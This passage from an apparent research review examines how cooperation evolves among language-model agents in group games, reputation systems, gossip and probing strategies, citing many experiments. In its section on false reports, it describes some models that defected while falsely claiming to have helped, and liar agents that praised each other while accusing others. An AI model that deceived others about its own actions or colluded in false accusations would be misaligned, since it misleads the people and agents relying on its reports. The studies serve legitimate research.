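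After everyone had played at least four games, each user compared earnings with one other user and switched to that user's model and instruction with a probability given by the Fermi rule. Users could not see or copy each other's programs, so anyone who switched got a new program of the same type. Occasionally a user's model or instruction changed at random. The researchers ran each simulation for 2,000 generations, repeated it 100 times, and averaged the last 100 generations.

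| Game | Group size | Welfare efficiency | Efficiency if all always defect | Users with a Collective instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 4 | 65% | 0% | 40% |
| Public goods | 64 | 4% | 0% | 11% |
| Threshold | 4 | 57% | 14% | 18% |
| Threshold | 64 | 23% | 24% | 9% |
| Common-pool resource | 4 | 91% | 0% | 56% |
| Common-pool resource | 64 | 15% | 0% | 19% |

The two rows for each game describe separate populations, so a drop from 65 to 4 per cent is a difference between small and large groups, not a decline over time. The threshold game went worse in large groups than its 23 per cent suggests. The fourth column, calculated from the payoffs, shows that the users would have done slightly better if nobody had ever contributed. A few did contribute, but usually fewer than the 32 needed to prevent the disaster, so their contributions were wasted.

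The random changes are as likely to turn a Selfish user Collective as the reverse, so without selection half the users would be Collective on average. In the public goods game with groups of four, 40 per cent were Collective, so selection still worked against them, though far less than in groups of 64. Selection favoured Collective users only in the small-group common-pool game, and only slightly.

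The instructions are also an imperfect guide to behaviour. Welfare efficiency in the public goods game equals the share of moves that are contributions. With groups of four, 65 per cent of moves were contributions although only 40 per cent of users were Collective, so the Selfish programs must have contributed at least about 40 per cent of the time. In groups of 64, even the Collective programs contributed on fewer than half their moves. In the small-group common-pool game, 84 per cent of users ended up with Gemini, split almost evenly between the two instructions, so selection there was mostly between models.

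Willis and colleagues tested each model separately, mixing its Collective and Selfish programs in every proportion in groups of 4, 16, 64 and 256. The results show why the choice of model matters. In the public goods game, groups with a majority of GPT's Selfish programs came close to universal defection, while Gemini's Selfish programs kept contributing for most of the match and welfare stayed fairly high. But Gemini did badly in the large common-pool games. A group of 64 Collective Gemini programs reached only 50 per cent efficiency, while Claude and GPT did well with the same instruction. A developer who tested Gemini only in groups of four would have judged it the safest of the three for managing a shared resource.

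In the threshold game, all three models did best when only about half of the group was Collective. Only half the players need to contribute, and the Collective programs tend to keep contributing after the threshold is met. A Selfish program can therefore stop contributing without causing the disaster, and so earn more than everyone who still contributes.

### Why small groups protected cooperation

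Willis and colleagues attribute the better results in small groups to group selection. Some groups of four will contain only Collective users by chance, and if those groups do very well, other users will copy their members. When 40 per cent of users are Collective, about 2.6 per cent of random groups of four are entirely Collective, compared with effectively no groups of 64.

Contributing can earn more than defecting on average only if it makes others contribute later in the match, so lucky groups can't be the whole explanation. If every program either always contributed or always defected, a contributor in a random group of four would still earn half a point a round less than a defector on average, and contributors would disappear from small groups as well.

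Many of the programs do respond this way. The researchers ran each one through every possible sequence of the other players' moves in a seven-round, four-player game. In the public goods game, the Collective programs from Claude and GPT roughly followed the rule of contributing when at least one of the other three players had done so in the last round. Gemini's were closer to contributing only when all three had. These are the tolerant and strict versions of conditional cooperation from the previous section. There, strict cooperators had to make up 30 per cent of the population to out-earn defectors in groups of four, and 95 per cent in groups of 64.

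Because the multiplier in the public goods game stays at 2, a contributor also loses nearly twice as much per unit in groups of 64 as in groups of four. Raising the multiplier to 32 in groups of 64 would keep the return at half a unit per unit contributed and show how much of the collapse comes from group size itself.

In the common-pool game, a single defector's effect is also diluted in larger groups. One defector among four reduces the next round's stock by 16 per cent, but one among 64 reduces it by only 0.8 per cent. The models' programs respond mainly to the stock, so in a large group they have almost nothing to react to until many players are already taking too much.

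### Why the pair and group experiments disagree

Aggressive agents usually lose in the experiments with pairs, but Selfish users take over in groups of 64. Zúñiga Bolívar says the group study found that newer models make outcomes worse, and suggests that population size or the method of selection might explain the conflict. The version of the group study presented in May 2026 compares three recent models with each other, so it offers no evidence that newer models are worse than older ones. Both sets of experiments included GPT-5.4 Mini. Its aggressive strategies took over in only 2 per cent of runs in the most favourable pairwise condition, but its Selfish programs made up 65 per cent of the population in the public goods game with large groups. The prompts differ somewhat, but the model is unlikely to explain a reversal this large.

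The imitation rules differ a lot. In the twelve-agent population, with GPT-5.4 Mini's Default strategies and an equal start, a cooperative agent is about twice as likely as an aggressive one to be copied. The Fermi rule gives a smaller advantage, but it adds up over 2,000 generations. In a large public goods group, a user whose program always contributes will switch to an average defector's setup with probability 0.58, and the defector will switch the other way with probability 0.42. The twelve-agent runs also stop as soon as one attitude takes over, so early chance events can decide the outcome, while random changes in the larger population gradually erase the effect of the starting mix.

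But Willis and colleagues got very different results for groups of 4 and 64 using the same rule, so the rule can't explain the difference. Changing the strength of selection changed their numbers, but larger groups still carried the greater risk.

Matches last 1,000 rounds in the pairwise experiments and 20 in the group experiments, which favours cooperation in the pairwise ones. Longer matches would probably help the small groups cooperate too, but the previous section's calculation suggests that they would do little for groups of 64.

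The assistants play anonymously, but even if they could identify a defector, they could not punish only that player. Knowing who defected would help only if they could also, for example, exclude that player or treat it differently in a second game.

The most likely explanation is therefore that players can retaliate precisely in a pair but not in a large group, and that the lower return on each contribution reduces cooperation further. Running the same programs in groups of every size from two up, with the return held constant, would test this directly. The multiplier would have to change for the smallest groups, because a two-player public goods game with a multiplier of 2 gives contributors their whole unit back and isn't a dilemma. Results for intermediate sizes also can't be safely interpolated from those for 4 and 64 players. Flint et al. (2026), in *Group size effects and collective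 misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, found that interaction can amplify or even overturn individual models' preferences, and that these effects change nonlinearly with group size.

### Copying whole groups

In these simulations, users copy individual agents. An operator who runs teams of agents could instead compare teams and replace the worst with copies of the best. In a public goods game, selection would then favor contributors instead of defectors, because the team with more contributors always has the higher average payoff, even though defectors earn the most within each team.

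In the earlier example with two groups of four, the group with four cooperators averages 2 points per member, and the group with one cooperator averages 1.25. Replacing the second group with a copy of the first makes all eight agents cooperators. Celiktemel and colleagues (2026) report an effect of this kind in *Group Selection Promotes Prosocial Prompts in Populations of LLM Agents*.

Selection between groups works only if the groups differ. If half the population cooperates and groups form at random, the share of cooperators in a group typically differs from one half by about 25 percentage points in groups of four, but by only about 6 points in groups of 64. Large teams would therefore be nearly alike, and copying the best of them would achieve little unless something kept cooperators together. An operator who also lets agents copy successful teammates would undo some of the benefit, because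 copying within a team favours defectors.

### Networks and language

A network can keep cooperators together without fixed teams, because agents play and copy only their neighbours. *Evolution of Cooperation in LLM Societies* studied 50 GPT-4o agents playing the repeated prisoner's dilemma on networks of different shapes. Each agent's strategy was a prompt in English, French or Hindi, and these prompts spread and mutated over 100 generations.

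Cooperation survived in every language and on every network, but to varying degrees. It was highest on scale-free networks, where a few agents have many connections and most have few. It swung between extremes when every agent was connected to every other or when all connections ran through one central agent. More cooperation usually went with higher earnings, except on those last two kinds of network.

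Results also varied by language. French populations were the most volatile, Hindi populations drifted towards defection, and English populations kept a balanced mix of strategies. A company that tests its agents in English and deploys them in Hindi may therefore get a different outcome, even with the same model and the same game. Only one model was tested, however, so these results don't establish general properties of the languages.

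*Static network structure cannot stabilize cooperation among Large Language Model agents* (2024) reported an earlier, less encouraging result. Its agents played on a ring, each with a fixed number of neighbours. The usual rule for such networks is that cooperation becomes established if the benefit of a cooperative act, divided by its cost, is greater than the number of neighbours. The rule relies on assortment, the difference between cooperators' and defectors' surroundings written earlier as p − q. A fixed ring allows cooperators to cluster, but clusters may never form if models change their moves for reasons unrelated to how well their neighbours are doing. That could explain why cooperation lasted when prompts were copied across a network but not in this experiment, although the two experiments differ in other ways.

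de Curtò and de Zarza raise a related objection to simulated societies of language models. The agents usually change strategy by reasoning in words about what has happened, without any of the evolutionary mechanisms known to govern cooperation on networks. Their alternative combines the models' reasoning with evolutionary game theory.

### Separating selection from drift and biased copying

A population can change even when success doesn't affect which agents get copied. One cause is drift, in which some types spread by luck and repeated runs move in different directions. Another is biased copying, in which the copying process keeps changing agents in the same direction. For example, a model asked to reword a prompt tends to make it more polite. Biased copying produces similar changes across repeated runs, so it looks very much like selection.

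The experiments of Willis and colleagues and of Zúñiga Bolívar largely avoid this problem. Their agents copy an attitude as an exact label, so the result expected from chance alone can be calculated, as with the 33 and 67 per cent above. This calculation isn't available when a language model rewrites the strategies or the agents adapt by reasoning. *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (2025) shows the difference within one common-pool game. Its rule-based agents copy the numerical settings of higher earners with small mutations. Its language-model agents see how others fared, propose norms in words and vote on them, so the result also depends on the model's own tendencies and the wording of the prompt.

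Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, used a control that would suit any of these experiments. Twenty agents had to solve arithmetic problems with five-digit numbers. All ran Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives before each task. Every agent started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for each answer. One market fined agents 500 units for a wrong answer. The other had no fine for mistakes but charged 1 unit for each token of output (a word or piece of a word). When an agent went bankrupt, Claude wrote its replacement's prompt by varying the prompt of one of the five most profitable survivors.

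The agents never learned the payment rules or their own results, so their behavior could not have been a deliberate strategy. A third, neutral condition involved no money. In it, two randomly chosen agents were removed each round, and Claude created replacements by rewording the prompts of randomly chosen survivors. The table gives averages from ten runs of 25 rounds.

| Condition | Correct answers, first round | Correct answers, last round |
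|---|---|---|
| Fined for mistakes | 37% | 94% |
| Charged for tokens | 37% | 10% |
| Neutral | 38% | 67% |

Accuracy rose by 57 percentage points in the first market and fell by 27 in the second. But it also rose by 29 points in the neutral populations, where success made no difference. Compared with those populations, selection raised accuracy by 27 points in the first market, about half the raw change, and lowered it by 57 in the second, about twice the raw change.

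The correction is only approximate. The rise in the neutral populations wasn't statistically significant over ten runs, so it could be drift, though Pilgrim and colleagues say they can't exclude a bias in the rewording. The neutral populations also replaced two agents a round, while the market that fined mistakes replaced 0.74 on average. The neutral prompts were therefore reworded more often, which may exaggerate how much that market would have improved anyway. The token market replaced 1.99 agents a round, so the comparison is fairer there.

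Tracing the agents' ancestry can mislead in the same way, because a prompt family can spread through a population without having any advantage. In the neutral condition, where no agent had an advantage, an average of only 6.7 of the 20 original lines of descent survived to the last round. In the token market, an average of 1.3 lines survived, and in eight of ten runs every remaining agent descended from a single founder, which never happened in the neutral runs.

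In the token market, selection also changed a trait that was neither rewarded nor penalized: accuracy. Shorter answers cost less, so the prompts that spread told Claude to answer without writing out its working. Accuracy collapsed because Claude gets more sums wrong when it writes out less working. Cooperation could rise or fall in the same way if the prompts that save money or finish tasks quickly also happen to make agents more or less considerate of others.

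The same control could show why the Hindi prompts drifted towards defection. If they still did so when parents were chosen at random, the cause would be how GPT-4o rewrites Hindi rather than the payoffs to defectors. Pilgrim and colleagues note that Vallinder and Hughes's donor-game experiment, in which agents pass strategy advice to the next generation, also doesn't separate the effects of rewriting and payoffs.

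## Reputation among agents that rarely meet twice

Tit-for-tat works only if the same two players meet again. An AI agent that buys parts or books travel for its user may deal with thousands of other agents and meet most of them only once, so most can't repay it for how it treated them. Indirect reciprocity, in which an agent treats a partner according to how that partner treated others, can work without a second meeting. *Reputation Effects in Public and Private Interactions* notes that people in experiments help those who have helped others, and that internet commerce depends largely on reputation systems because buyers respond to sellers' reputations.

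### How often donors must know a record

Researchers usually study indirect reciprocity with the donation game. Two players meet at random, and one, the donor, can give up an amount c so that the other, the recipient, gains a larger amount b. Players take both roles over time, so everyone gains if everyone helps, but each donor keeps c by refusing. The coin machine in *The Evolution of Trust* is two donation games played at once, with c = 1 and b = 3.

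Suppose nearly everyone discriminates, which means that they help unless they know the recipient has refused to help others. A donor knows the recipient's record with probability q. Over one turn in each role:

- A discriminator pays c and receives b, so it earns b − c.
- A lone defector pays nothing and receives b only from donors who don't know its record, so it earns (1 − q)b.

The discriminator earns more when b − c > (1 − q)b, which simplifies to

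q > c ÷ b

With a cost of 1 and a benefit of 3, cooperation lasts only if donors know the recipient's record more than a third of the time. If they know it half the time, a discriminator earns 2 and a defector earns 1.5. If they know it a quarter of the time, the defector earns 2.25 and defection spreads.

This condition keeps defectors out of a cooperative population but doesn't get cooperation started. When a share x of the population discriminates and the rest always refuse, discriminators earn more if

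x > c(1 − q) ÷ (q(b − c))

With the same payoffs, discriminators need to make up 75 per cent of the population if donors know 40 per cent of records, 50 per cent if they know half, and about 6 per cent if they know 90 per cent. The calculation assumes that refusing to help a defector leaves the refuser's own record clean, whereas in the first well-known model of reputation such a refusal damages it.

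### Image scoring and justified refusals

*Evolution of indirect reciprocity by image scoring* (Nowak and Sigmund, 1998) showed that selection can favour helping those who have helped others, even if the same two players never meet again. Under image scoring, players raise their score by helping and lower it by refusing, and donors help recipients whose score is high enough.

Image scoring is flawed because refusing to help lowers a player's score even when the recipient is a defector. Suppose donors look only at a recipient's last move. A donor who refuses to help a known defector saves c, but the next donor it needs help from will know about the refusal with probability q, so it expects to lose qb. Image scoring deters defectors only if q is greater than c/b, which means that qb is greater than c, so whenever the rule works, a player who refuses to help a defector loses more than it saves.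 Players who help everybody therefore do better than discriminators when there are defectors, and equally well when there are none. As these players spread, they make it easier for defectors to spread too, much as unconditional cooperators do among tit-for-tat players.

Image scoring also works badly when players make mistakes. If Ann fails to help Bob by mistake, the next donor refuses to help Ann, another donor then refuses to help that donor, and so on, much as two Copycats take turns retaliating. According to *Social norms and group-bounded indirect reciprocity*, later theoretical work found that image scoring can't stabilise cooperation if players sometimes fail to give help they intended to give.

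The solution is to consider whom a player refused to help. Hisashi Ohtsuki and Yoh Iwasa searched all the rules that judge a donor by its action, its own reputation and the recipient's reputation, where a reputation is either good or bad. Each rule covers eight situations, so there are 256 possible rules. Combining these with the 16 possible rules for when to help gives 4,096 strategies. Eight of them, now known as the leading eight, maintain cooperation and resist invasion despite occasional errors. The table shows the reputation a donor gets under these eight.

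| Donor's reputation | Recipient's reputation | If the donor helps | If the donor refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good or bad | Good | Good | Bad |
| Good | Bad | Varies | Good |
| Bad | Bad | Varies | Varies |

The three entries that vary can be filled in eight ways, one for each strategy. Under simple standing, for example, an agent loses its good reputation only by refusing to help a recipient with a good reputation. Under stern judging, an agent also gets a bad reputation for helping a recipient with a bad one.

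All eight strategies limit the damage from Ann's mistake. The donor who refuses Ann keeps a good reputation, so nobody refuses that donor, and Ann recovers by helping the next good recipient she meets. *Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise* (Glynatsi, Hilbe and Murase, 2025) derives exactly which norms are stable when reputations are public and errors occur, and its conditions reproduce the leading eight.

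### When observers disagree

When reputations are public, everyone holds the same opinion of each player, even if that opinion is mistaken. Hilbe, Schmid and colleagues (2018), in *Indirect reciprocity with private, noisy, and incomplete information*, studied players who each keep their own record of who is good or bad. Suppose Carol misreads something Bob did and now thinks he is bad. She refuses to help him, believing this is justified. Observers who think Bob is good mark her as bad for refusing him. They then refuse to help her too, which looks wrong to anyone who didn't see her refuse Bob.

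Under stern judging, two observers who disagree about the recipient will also disagree about the donor, whatever the donor does. They also disagree if they share an opinion of the recipient but one of them misreads the action. With a 5 per cent error rate, exactly one of two observers misreads an action 9.5 per cent of the time. If a share d of opinions conflict now, the share after the next round of judgments is about

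d + 0.095 × (1 − 2d)

If two observers start in full agreement, their rate of disagreement rises to 44 per cent after ten rounds and approaches 50 per cent, the level expected by chance. In the simulations by Hilbe and colleagues, reputations under stern judging did become random.

Those simulations used populations of 50, in which players could adopt one of the leading eight, help everyone or help no one. The benefit was five times the cost. Bystanders saw 90 per cent of interactions and misread 5 per cent of what they saw. Players used four of the eight strategies, including simple standing and stern judging, less than 1 per cent of the time. Under these four, a bad player earns a good reputation by refusing to help another bad player, so defectors pass as good more easily when there are more of them. Players used a fifth strategy half the time, but those using it considered everyone bad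 and never helped.

Only consistent standing did well against both alternatives, accounting for 89 per cent of the time. It resembles stern judging, except that when two bad players meet, the donor earns a good reputation by helping. Even so, the cooperation rate rarely exceeded 65 per cent. Consistent standing always recovers from a single disagreement, but slowly enough for new errors to occur in the meantime.

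Researchers have proposed several remedies:

- **A shared institution.** One body judges every interaction, and everyone adopts its verdict. *The evolution of indirect reciprocity under action and assessment generosity* points out that models with public reputations already assume such an authority. An online marketplace could supply it to its agents. Its mistakes would reach everyone, but they wouldn't cause disagreements.
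- **Gossip.** Hilbe and colleagues suggest that norms which fail under private judgment may work if players discuss what they saw. They cite an experiment in which gossip brought people's behaviour into line even though everyone had watched the same interaction.
- **Finer scores.** *Quantitative assessment can stabilize indirect reciprocity under imperfect information* replaces good and bad with a numerical scale, so one misread action shifts a score slightly instead of reversing it.
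- **Tolerant rules.** *Local stability of cooperation in a continuous model of indirect reciprocity* traces differences in how fast the leading eight recover to how they judge a good player who helps a bad one. If observers approve, then a donor who helps Bob keeps a good reputation even with those who think Bob is bad.

However, tolerance also makes defectors harder to identify. The leading eight also require more information than image scoring, because an observer must know the recipient's reputation to tell whether a refusal was justified. Nakamura and Masuda (2011) point out in *Indirect Reciprocity under Incomplete Observation* that earlier models allowed donors to lack this information but assumed that observers had it.

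### Why records are harder to read in group games

In a public goods game, a player who refuses to contribute might be free-riding or justifiably retaliating against one bad member. To tell which, an observer has to know the reputation of every other member. If observers know each reputation with probability 0.9, they know the reputations of all three other members in a group of four 73 per cent of the time. In a group of 64, they know all 63 only about 0.13 per cent of the time.

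Wei, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect reciprocity beyond pairwise interactions*, assumed public reputations and searched for stable norms in groups of three. Of the 262,144 combinations of a norm and a strategy, 656 sustained some cooperation and resisted every other strategy when the multiplier was 2 and errors occurred 2 per cent of the time. With a multiplier of 1.1, 128 remained. In all 128, a good player contributes if both others are good and withholds if exactly one is bad, a rule Wei and colleagues call "all good, help; one bad, halt". If good players withheld only when both others were bad, free-riders would already have spread by the time they reacted.

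A similar pattern appeared in groups of four. In much larger groups, the same rule would probably stop cooperation most of the time. Even if 98 per cent of the population is good, a member's groupmates are all good 28 per cent of the time in a random group of 64, compared with 94 per cent in a group of four.

Groups can also get stuck with mostly bad reputations. In pairs, reputations under a given norm and strategy always return to the same long-run level, however many players start out bad. In groups of three, 12 of the 128 combinations of norm and strategy have a tipping point. If too few players start out good, bad players almost never join a group where they could redeem themselves, and nearly everyone ends up bad. Wei and colleagues recommend norms that offer second chances, institutions that restore reputations after good behaviour, and limits on false accusations. Wrongly marking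 players as good makes cooperators and defectors harder to tell apart, but it can also help a population recover when nearly everyone has a bad reputation.

Language models don't apply this rule unprompted. Wei and colleagues asked GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to judge every situation in the three-player game, 50 times each. Both mostly approved of contributing and disapproved of withholding, as in image scoring. Telling the models what the leading eight have in common, or that the norm had to resist free-riding, made them more willing to approve of withholding help from bad players. But when exactly one member was bad, they approved of withholding in only a minority of cases. A population that relied on such lenient judgments would be open to free-riders.

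### A donor game over ten generations

In *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, Vallinder and Hughes (2024) tested whether language models could develop indirect reciprocity without being given a norm. Twelve agents running the same model each started with 10 units. In each of 12 rounds, donors chose how much to give up, and recipients got double that amount. No agent met the same partner twice, and none knew how many rounds there would be.

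Donors saw what the recipient had given the last time it was a donor. They also saw what the agent that received that gift had given before that, and so on for up to three rounds back. After the game, the six richest agents survived. Six new agents read the survivors' strategies and scores, then wrote their own strategies before the game started again. Each model had five runs of ten generations.

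Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet became more cooperative on average. Its best runs reached thousands of units per agent, compared with hundreds for Gemini 1.5 Flash and a few dozen for GPT-4o. These gaps exaggerate the differences in behaviour, because donations compound. The average would end at 394 units if everyone gave away half of their units every round, about 5,400 if everyone gave 80 per cent, and 30,720 if everyone gave everything.

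Claude's success also varied between runs. In the three runs where cooperation grew, first-generation agents gave on average 50, 53 and 54 per cent. In the two where it didn't, they gave 44 and 47 per cent. Vallinder and Hughes suspect a threshold for initial generosity, which would fit the tipping points in the theory, but five runs are too few to establish one.

Shortening the history to one round weakened the growth of cooperation for Claude and removed Gemini's small gains. We would expect this from the leading eight, since a donor who sees only the recipient's last gift can't tell whether a small gift was justified. Another possible explanation is that donors can learn more from a longer history about how generous the population is.

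Some of Claude's improvement may have come from biased copying rather than selection, since new Claude agents were often more generous than the survivors whose advice they had read, while new GPT-4o agents were often less generous. *In Search of Machine Normativity* (2026) adds that experiments like this one show that models can sustain norms, but not what models treat as at stake when no experimenter has set the payoffs.

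The models date from 2024, and later ones may behave differently. The agents in each population also all used the same model, while real populations will usually include several.

### Gossip between agents

Vallinder and Hughes gave donors an accurate record, but in *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026), Zhu, Lin and colleagues had agents produce the record themselves. The agents played a donation game in which the same pair never met twice. After each round, the recipient posted a public message about the donor in one of five tones, from praise to harsh criticism, and everyone could read all the earlier messages. The prompts included an instruction to maximise one's own long-run payoff, but none to cooperate or keep track of reputations.

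In theory, gossip can sustain cooperation in a game without a fixed end. A donor gives up c now and, because it helped, receives b in the next round, when it becomes a recipient. This works if players value the next round at least c/b as much as the current one. Universal defection is also an equilibrium, as it is in repeated play between two partners.

The table shows how often donors helped in the open-ended game, averaged over five runs.

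| Model | Without gossip | With gossip |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 Reasoner | 0% | 100% |
| GPT-4o Mini | 36% | 99% |
| o4-mini | 0% | 98% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 Chat | 0% | 94% |
| LLaMA 4 Maverick | 0% | 94% |
| Kimi-K2-Instruct | 0% | 73% |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 0% | 69% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 8% | 60% |

Cooperation rose from an average of about 6 per cent to 86 per cent. The last three models had standard errors of 16 to 24 percentage points, so some of their populations probably cooperated almost fully while cooperation collapsed in others. When the researchers announced a last round, most reasoning models defected even with gossip, as backward induction predicts, but some chat models kept cooperating.

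When agents could post only a 0 or a 1 instead of a written message, cooperation dropped sharply unless the researchers told them which number counted as positive. Even when told, several models cooperated less than they did with written messages.

Each agent acted as donor only four times, so the experiment tests whether cooperation starts but not whether it lasts. *The Reciprocity Gradient* (2026), in which agents learn from payoffs alone how to use reputations, also notes that the gossip results depend on social reasoning the models already had from pretraining. The agents also had to post a message every round, and agents that are free to stay silent may share less information. *Do AI Agents Gossip?* (2026) found less gossip among agents on Moltbook, a forum for AI agents, than on a comparable human forum. In CoopEval, reputation was less effective than repeated play with the same partner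 at producing cooperation.

### New names

A software agent can often change its identity in seconds by getting a new account, which is much harder for a person. If donors help strangers who have no record, a defector that changes its name after every refusal always looks like a stranger. The chance that a donor knows its record falls to zero, so defecting gives a higher payoff than cooperating, however large the benefit b is.

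Donors could instead refuse to help newcomers until those newcomers have helped someone. If donors can see every record, a defector that changes its name then saves c once but loses the next benefit b, so it ends up worse off. Honest newcomers also lose that benefit. In an entirely new population nobody has a record, so someone has to help an agent without one, or agents have to earn trust in another way, such as by proving who owns them.

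*Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group* (Chen, 2026) provides evidence that an agent loses its track record when its name changes. Groups of eight agents, divided into two teams with arbitrary names, spent ten rounds sharing out points. Each agent then divided ten points between itself, a member of its own team and a member of the other team. With team labels hidden, agents still favoured teammates they knew by name. When the same recipients appeared under new names, the favouritism fell to about zero for 14 of 15 OpenAI models.

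When the labels were visible, new names made little difference for most models, because the agents relied on the labels instead. An agent without a record might also be judged by its provider or model. None of these experiments let agents choose to drop their names, so they don't show how often a language-model agent would do so to escape a bad record.

### Copies with one record

Many copies of an agent may operate under one name. Observers then see the name more often, so they can learn its record more easily. If one owner collects all the copies' earnings, that owner also bears all the losses from a bad reputation.

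The incentive changes if the copies work for different users. Suppose N copies share a record and donors look at its latest entry. A copy that refuses to help saves the cost c, but the next copy to need help loses the benefit b if the donor knows the record, which has probability q. The copy that refused has a 1/N chance of being the next to need help, so its own expected loss is only qb/N. With a benefit of 3 and a cost of 1, a copy gains by refusing once four copies share the record, even if every donor knows it. A good record is then a public good that each user would like the others to maintain.

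There is little evidence about how language models treat agents that are copies of one another, and the closest comes from Chen's work on teams. After a team member was caught cheating, 14 of the 15 models gave that member nothing, and 14 of the 15 changed what they gave its uninvolved teammates by less than one point out of ten. When an individual's record conflicted with its team's, the 11 stronger models went by the individual's record and the four smallest went by the team's. Judging teammates separately is fair when they have different habits, but it would be a mistake with identical copies, because one copy's cheating is good evidence about the rest.

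### Records that go out of date

A provider can replace the model behind an agent without changing the agent's name, which can leave the agent's record out of date. A defector with an outdated good record is as safe as one with no record. If a share u of records is out of date, donors recognise a defector with probability q(1 − u), which must exceed c/b to stop defectors from spreading. With a benefit of 3, a cost of 1 and donors who know 40 per cent of records, defectors can spread once more than a sixth of records are out of date.

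Models from the same company can respond very differently to the same history. In Chen's tests, ten rounds of shared history raised GPT-5.6 Sol's favouritism towards its own team by 5.1 points out of ten, and GPT-6 Astra's by 0.1. An agent that switched from one to the other would keep its record but behave quite differently. Users can cause a similar change by giving an agent new instructions.

An agent's record can be a poor guide to its future behaviour even if the agent has not changed. GPT-6 Astra split its points evenly in 590 of 592 replies during live play, but when Chen showed it an invented history in which each team had favoured its own members, it favoured its own team by 5.6 points. Its record of fairness had come from playing with other fair agents. No experiment described here replaced a model partway through a game and measured how long others kept trusting the old record.

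### False reports

In the theory behind the gossip experiment, a recipient's payoff doesn't depend on what it reports, so it has no incentive either to lie or to tell the truth, and a small bribe or grudge could be enough to make it lie. *A unified framework of direct and indirect reciprocity* (Schmid, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2021) describes two simulation studies in which players could fake their own reputation or misrepresent someone else's. Players tended to respond by ignoring outside information and relying only on their own experience.

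Zhu and colleagues tested language models against several kinds of deception. In one test, two agents always defected, praised each other and falsely accused everyone else. With most models, the honest agents still earned more on average than the two liars, because they compared the messages with their own experience and stopped helping agents that kept defecting. In another test, donors could report on themselves. Strong reasoning models mostly cooperated and told the truth, while some weaker models defected and claimed to have helped, which lowered their own payoffs in the long run.

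Checking other agents' messages against one's own experience works best when few agents lie and each has some experience to draw on. Someone who can easily create accounts could have hundreds of them vouch for one another. An agent that meets each partner only once would have almost nothing of its own to check their claims against.

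## Testing agents before and during play

Reputations can be missing, out of date or false. An agent that can't rely on a partner's record can cheat once and see how the partner reacts. Developers can run similar tests thousands of times before they release an agent.

### Probing a partner

Tester, David Gladstein's entry in Axelrod's second tournament, opens with a defection. If the other player ever defects, Tester cooperates in the next round, which Axelrod described as an apology, and then plays tit-for-tat for the rest of the match. If the other player keeps cooperating, Tester cooperates in rounds two and three and then defects every other round.

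With Axelrod's payoffs, the result depends heavily on the partner:

- An unconditional cooperator never retaliates. Once Tester is defecting every other round, it averages 4 points a round and its partner 1.5.
- Tit-for-tat retaliates in round two, Tester apologises in round three, and both cooperate from then on. Tester scores 5 in the first two rounds instead of 6, so the probe costs it one point. Without the apology, the two would take turns defecting.
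- Grim trigger never forgives. In a match of 151 rounds, the tournament's average, Tester scores 153, while steady cooperation would have earned it 453.

Tester never defects twice in a row, so tit-for-two-tats never retaliates against it. Axelrod found that tit-for-two-tats would have won his first tournament, but it came only 24th in the second, where Tester could exploit it.

In *The Evolution of Trust*, the Detective strategy cheats in round two and decides in round five whether to keep cheating. The table compares its score in a ten-round match with Copycat's score against the same partner.

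| Partner | From round five | Detective | Copycat | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always Cooperate | Detective cheats every round | 27 | 20 | +7 |
| Copycat | Both cooperate | 18 | 20 | −2 |
| Grudger | Both cheat | 3 | 20 | −17 |
| Always Cheat | Both cheat | −3 | −1 | −2 |

When Detectives are rare, they earn more than Copycats if unconditional cooperators make up more than 22 per cent of a population without Grudgers. If 10 per cent of the population are Grudgers, this threshold rises to 39 per cent. In very long matches, probing gives Detectives an advantage over Copycats only if unconditional cooperators outnumber Grudgers by more than two to one.

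A probe can also give the wrong answer. Knight and colleagues describe a program called Champion that cooperates for ten rounds whatever happens, then plays tit-for-tat for fifteen. By round five, Detective would classify Champion as a program that never retaliates and would then cheat every round. Champion would cheat back from round eleven.

*Learning through Probing* (2018) describes two other strategies, Sneaky and Forgetful Grudger. Sneaky defects whenever its partner's last three moves were all cooperative, so it keeps testing throughout the match. Forgetful Grudger retaliates for a fixed number of rounds, so a player loses less by probing it than by probing grim trigger.

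### Leaving a bad partner

A player who discovers a cheater could leave instead of retaliating, but cheaters could also keep moving to partners who don't know them. In Case's game, a cheater who moves every round earns more than a settled cooperator if more than two-thirds of the available partners cooperate with strangers, since the cheater gains 3 coins from each of them and the settled cooperator earns 2 a round. But cooperators who find each other stop looking for partners, so cheaters should be overrepresented among the players still looking. Leaving protects cooperation less well if something keeps breaking up pairs of cooperators.

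In *Super-additive Cooperation in Language Model Agents* (Tonini and Galke, 2025), six agents running the same language model played repeated prisoner's dilemmas, and either player could end a match after any round. Each agent had a limited number of rounds for the whole tournament, too few to play every match to its full length, so playing more rounds with a bad partner left fewer for better ones.

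The tournament had three versions. In the first, every agent played every other agent and aimed for the highest personal score. In the second, two teams of three competed, and agents played only members of the other team. The third had the same teams, but agents also played their teammates and aimed for a high score for both themselves and their team.

| Model | Cooperation, individuals | Cooperation, rival teams only | Cooperation, teammates and rivals |
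|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 22% | 23% | 32% |
| Phi-4 Reasoning | 21% | 13% | 43% |
| Cogito 14B | 50% | 59% | 55% |

Tonini and Galke conclude that repeated interaction and team rivalry together promote cooperation in Qwen3 and Phi-4. But most of the increase came from matches between teammates, and the payoffs largely explain it. Two teammates earn their team 6 points if both cooperate, 5 if one defects and 2 if both defect, so an agent trying to raise its team's score should cooperate with teammates anyway.

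Agents could leave in all three versions of the experiment, so it can't show how much the option to leave contributed to cooperation. Even with that option, cooperation was fairly low for two of the models. Rerunning the first version without the option would isolate its effect.

The threat of ending a relationship works only on a player who behaves differently when the relationship can continue. In *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026), people cooperated considerably more with a fixed partner than with changing partners. Most of the open models tested either cooperated at a high rate in both cases or cooperated more when partners changed. Such models may be easy targets for cheaters who move from partner to partner.

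### Reading code and mapping responses

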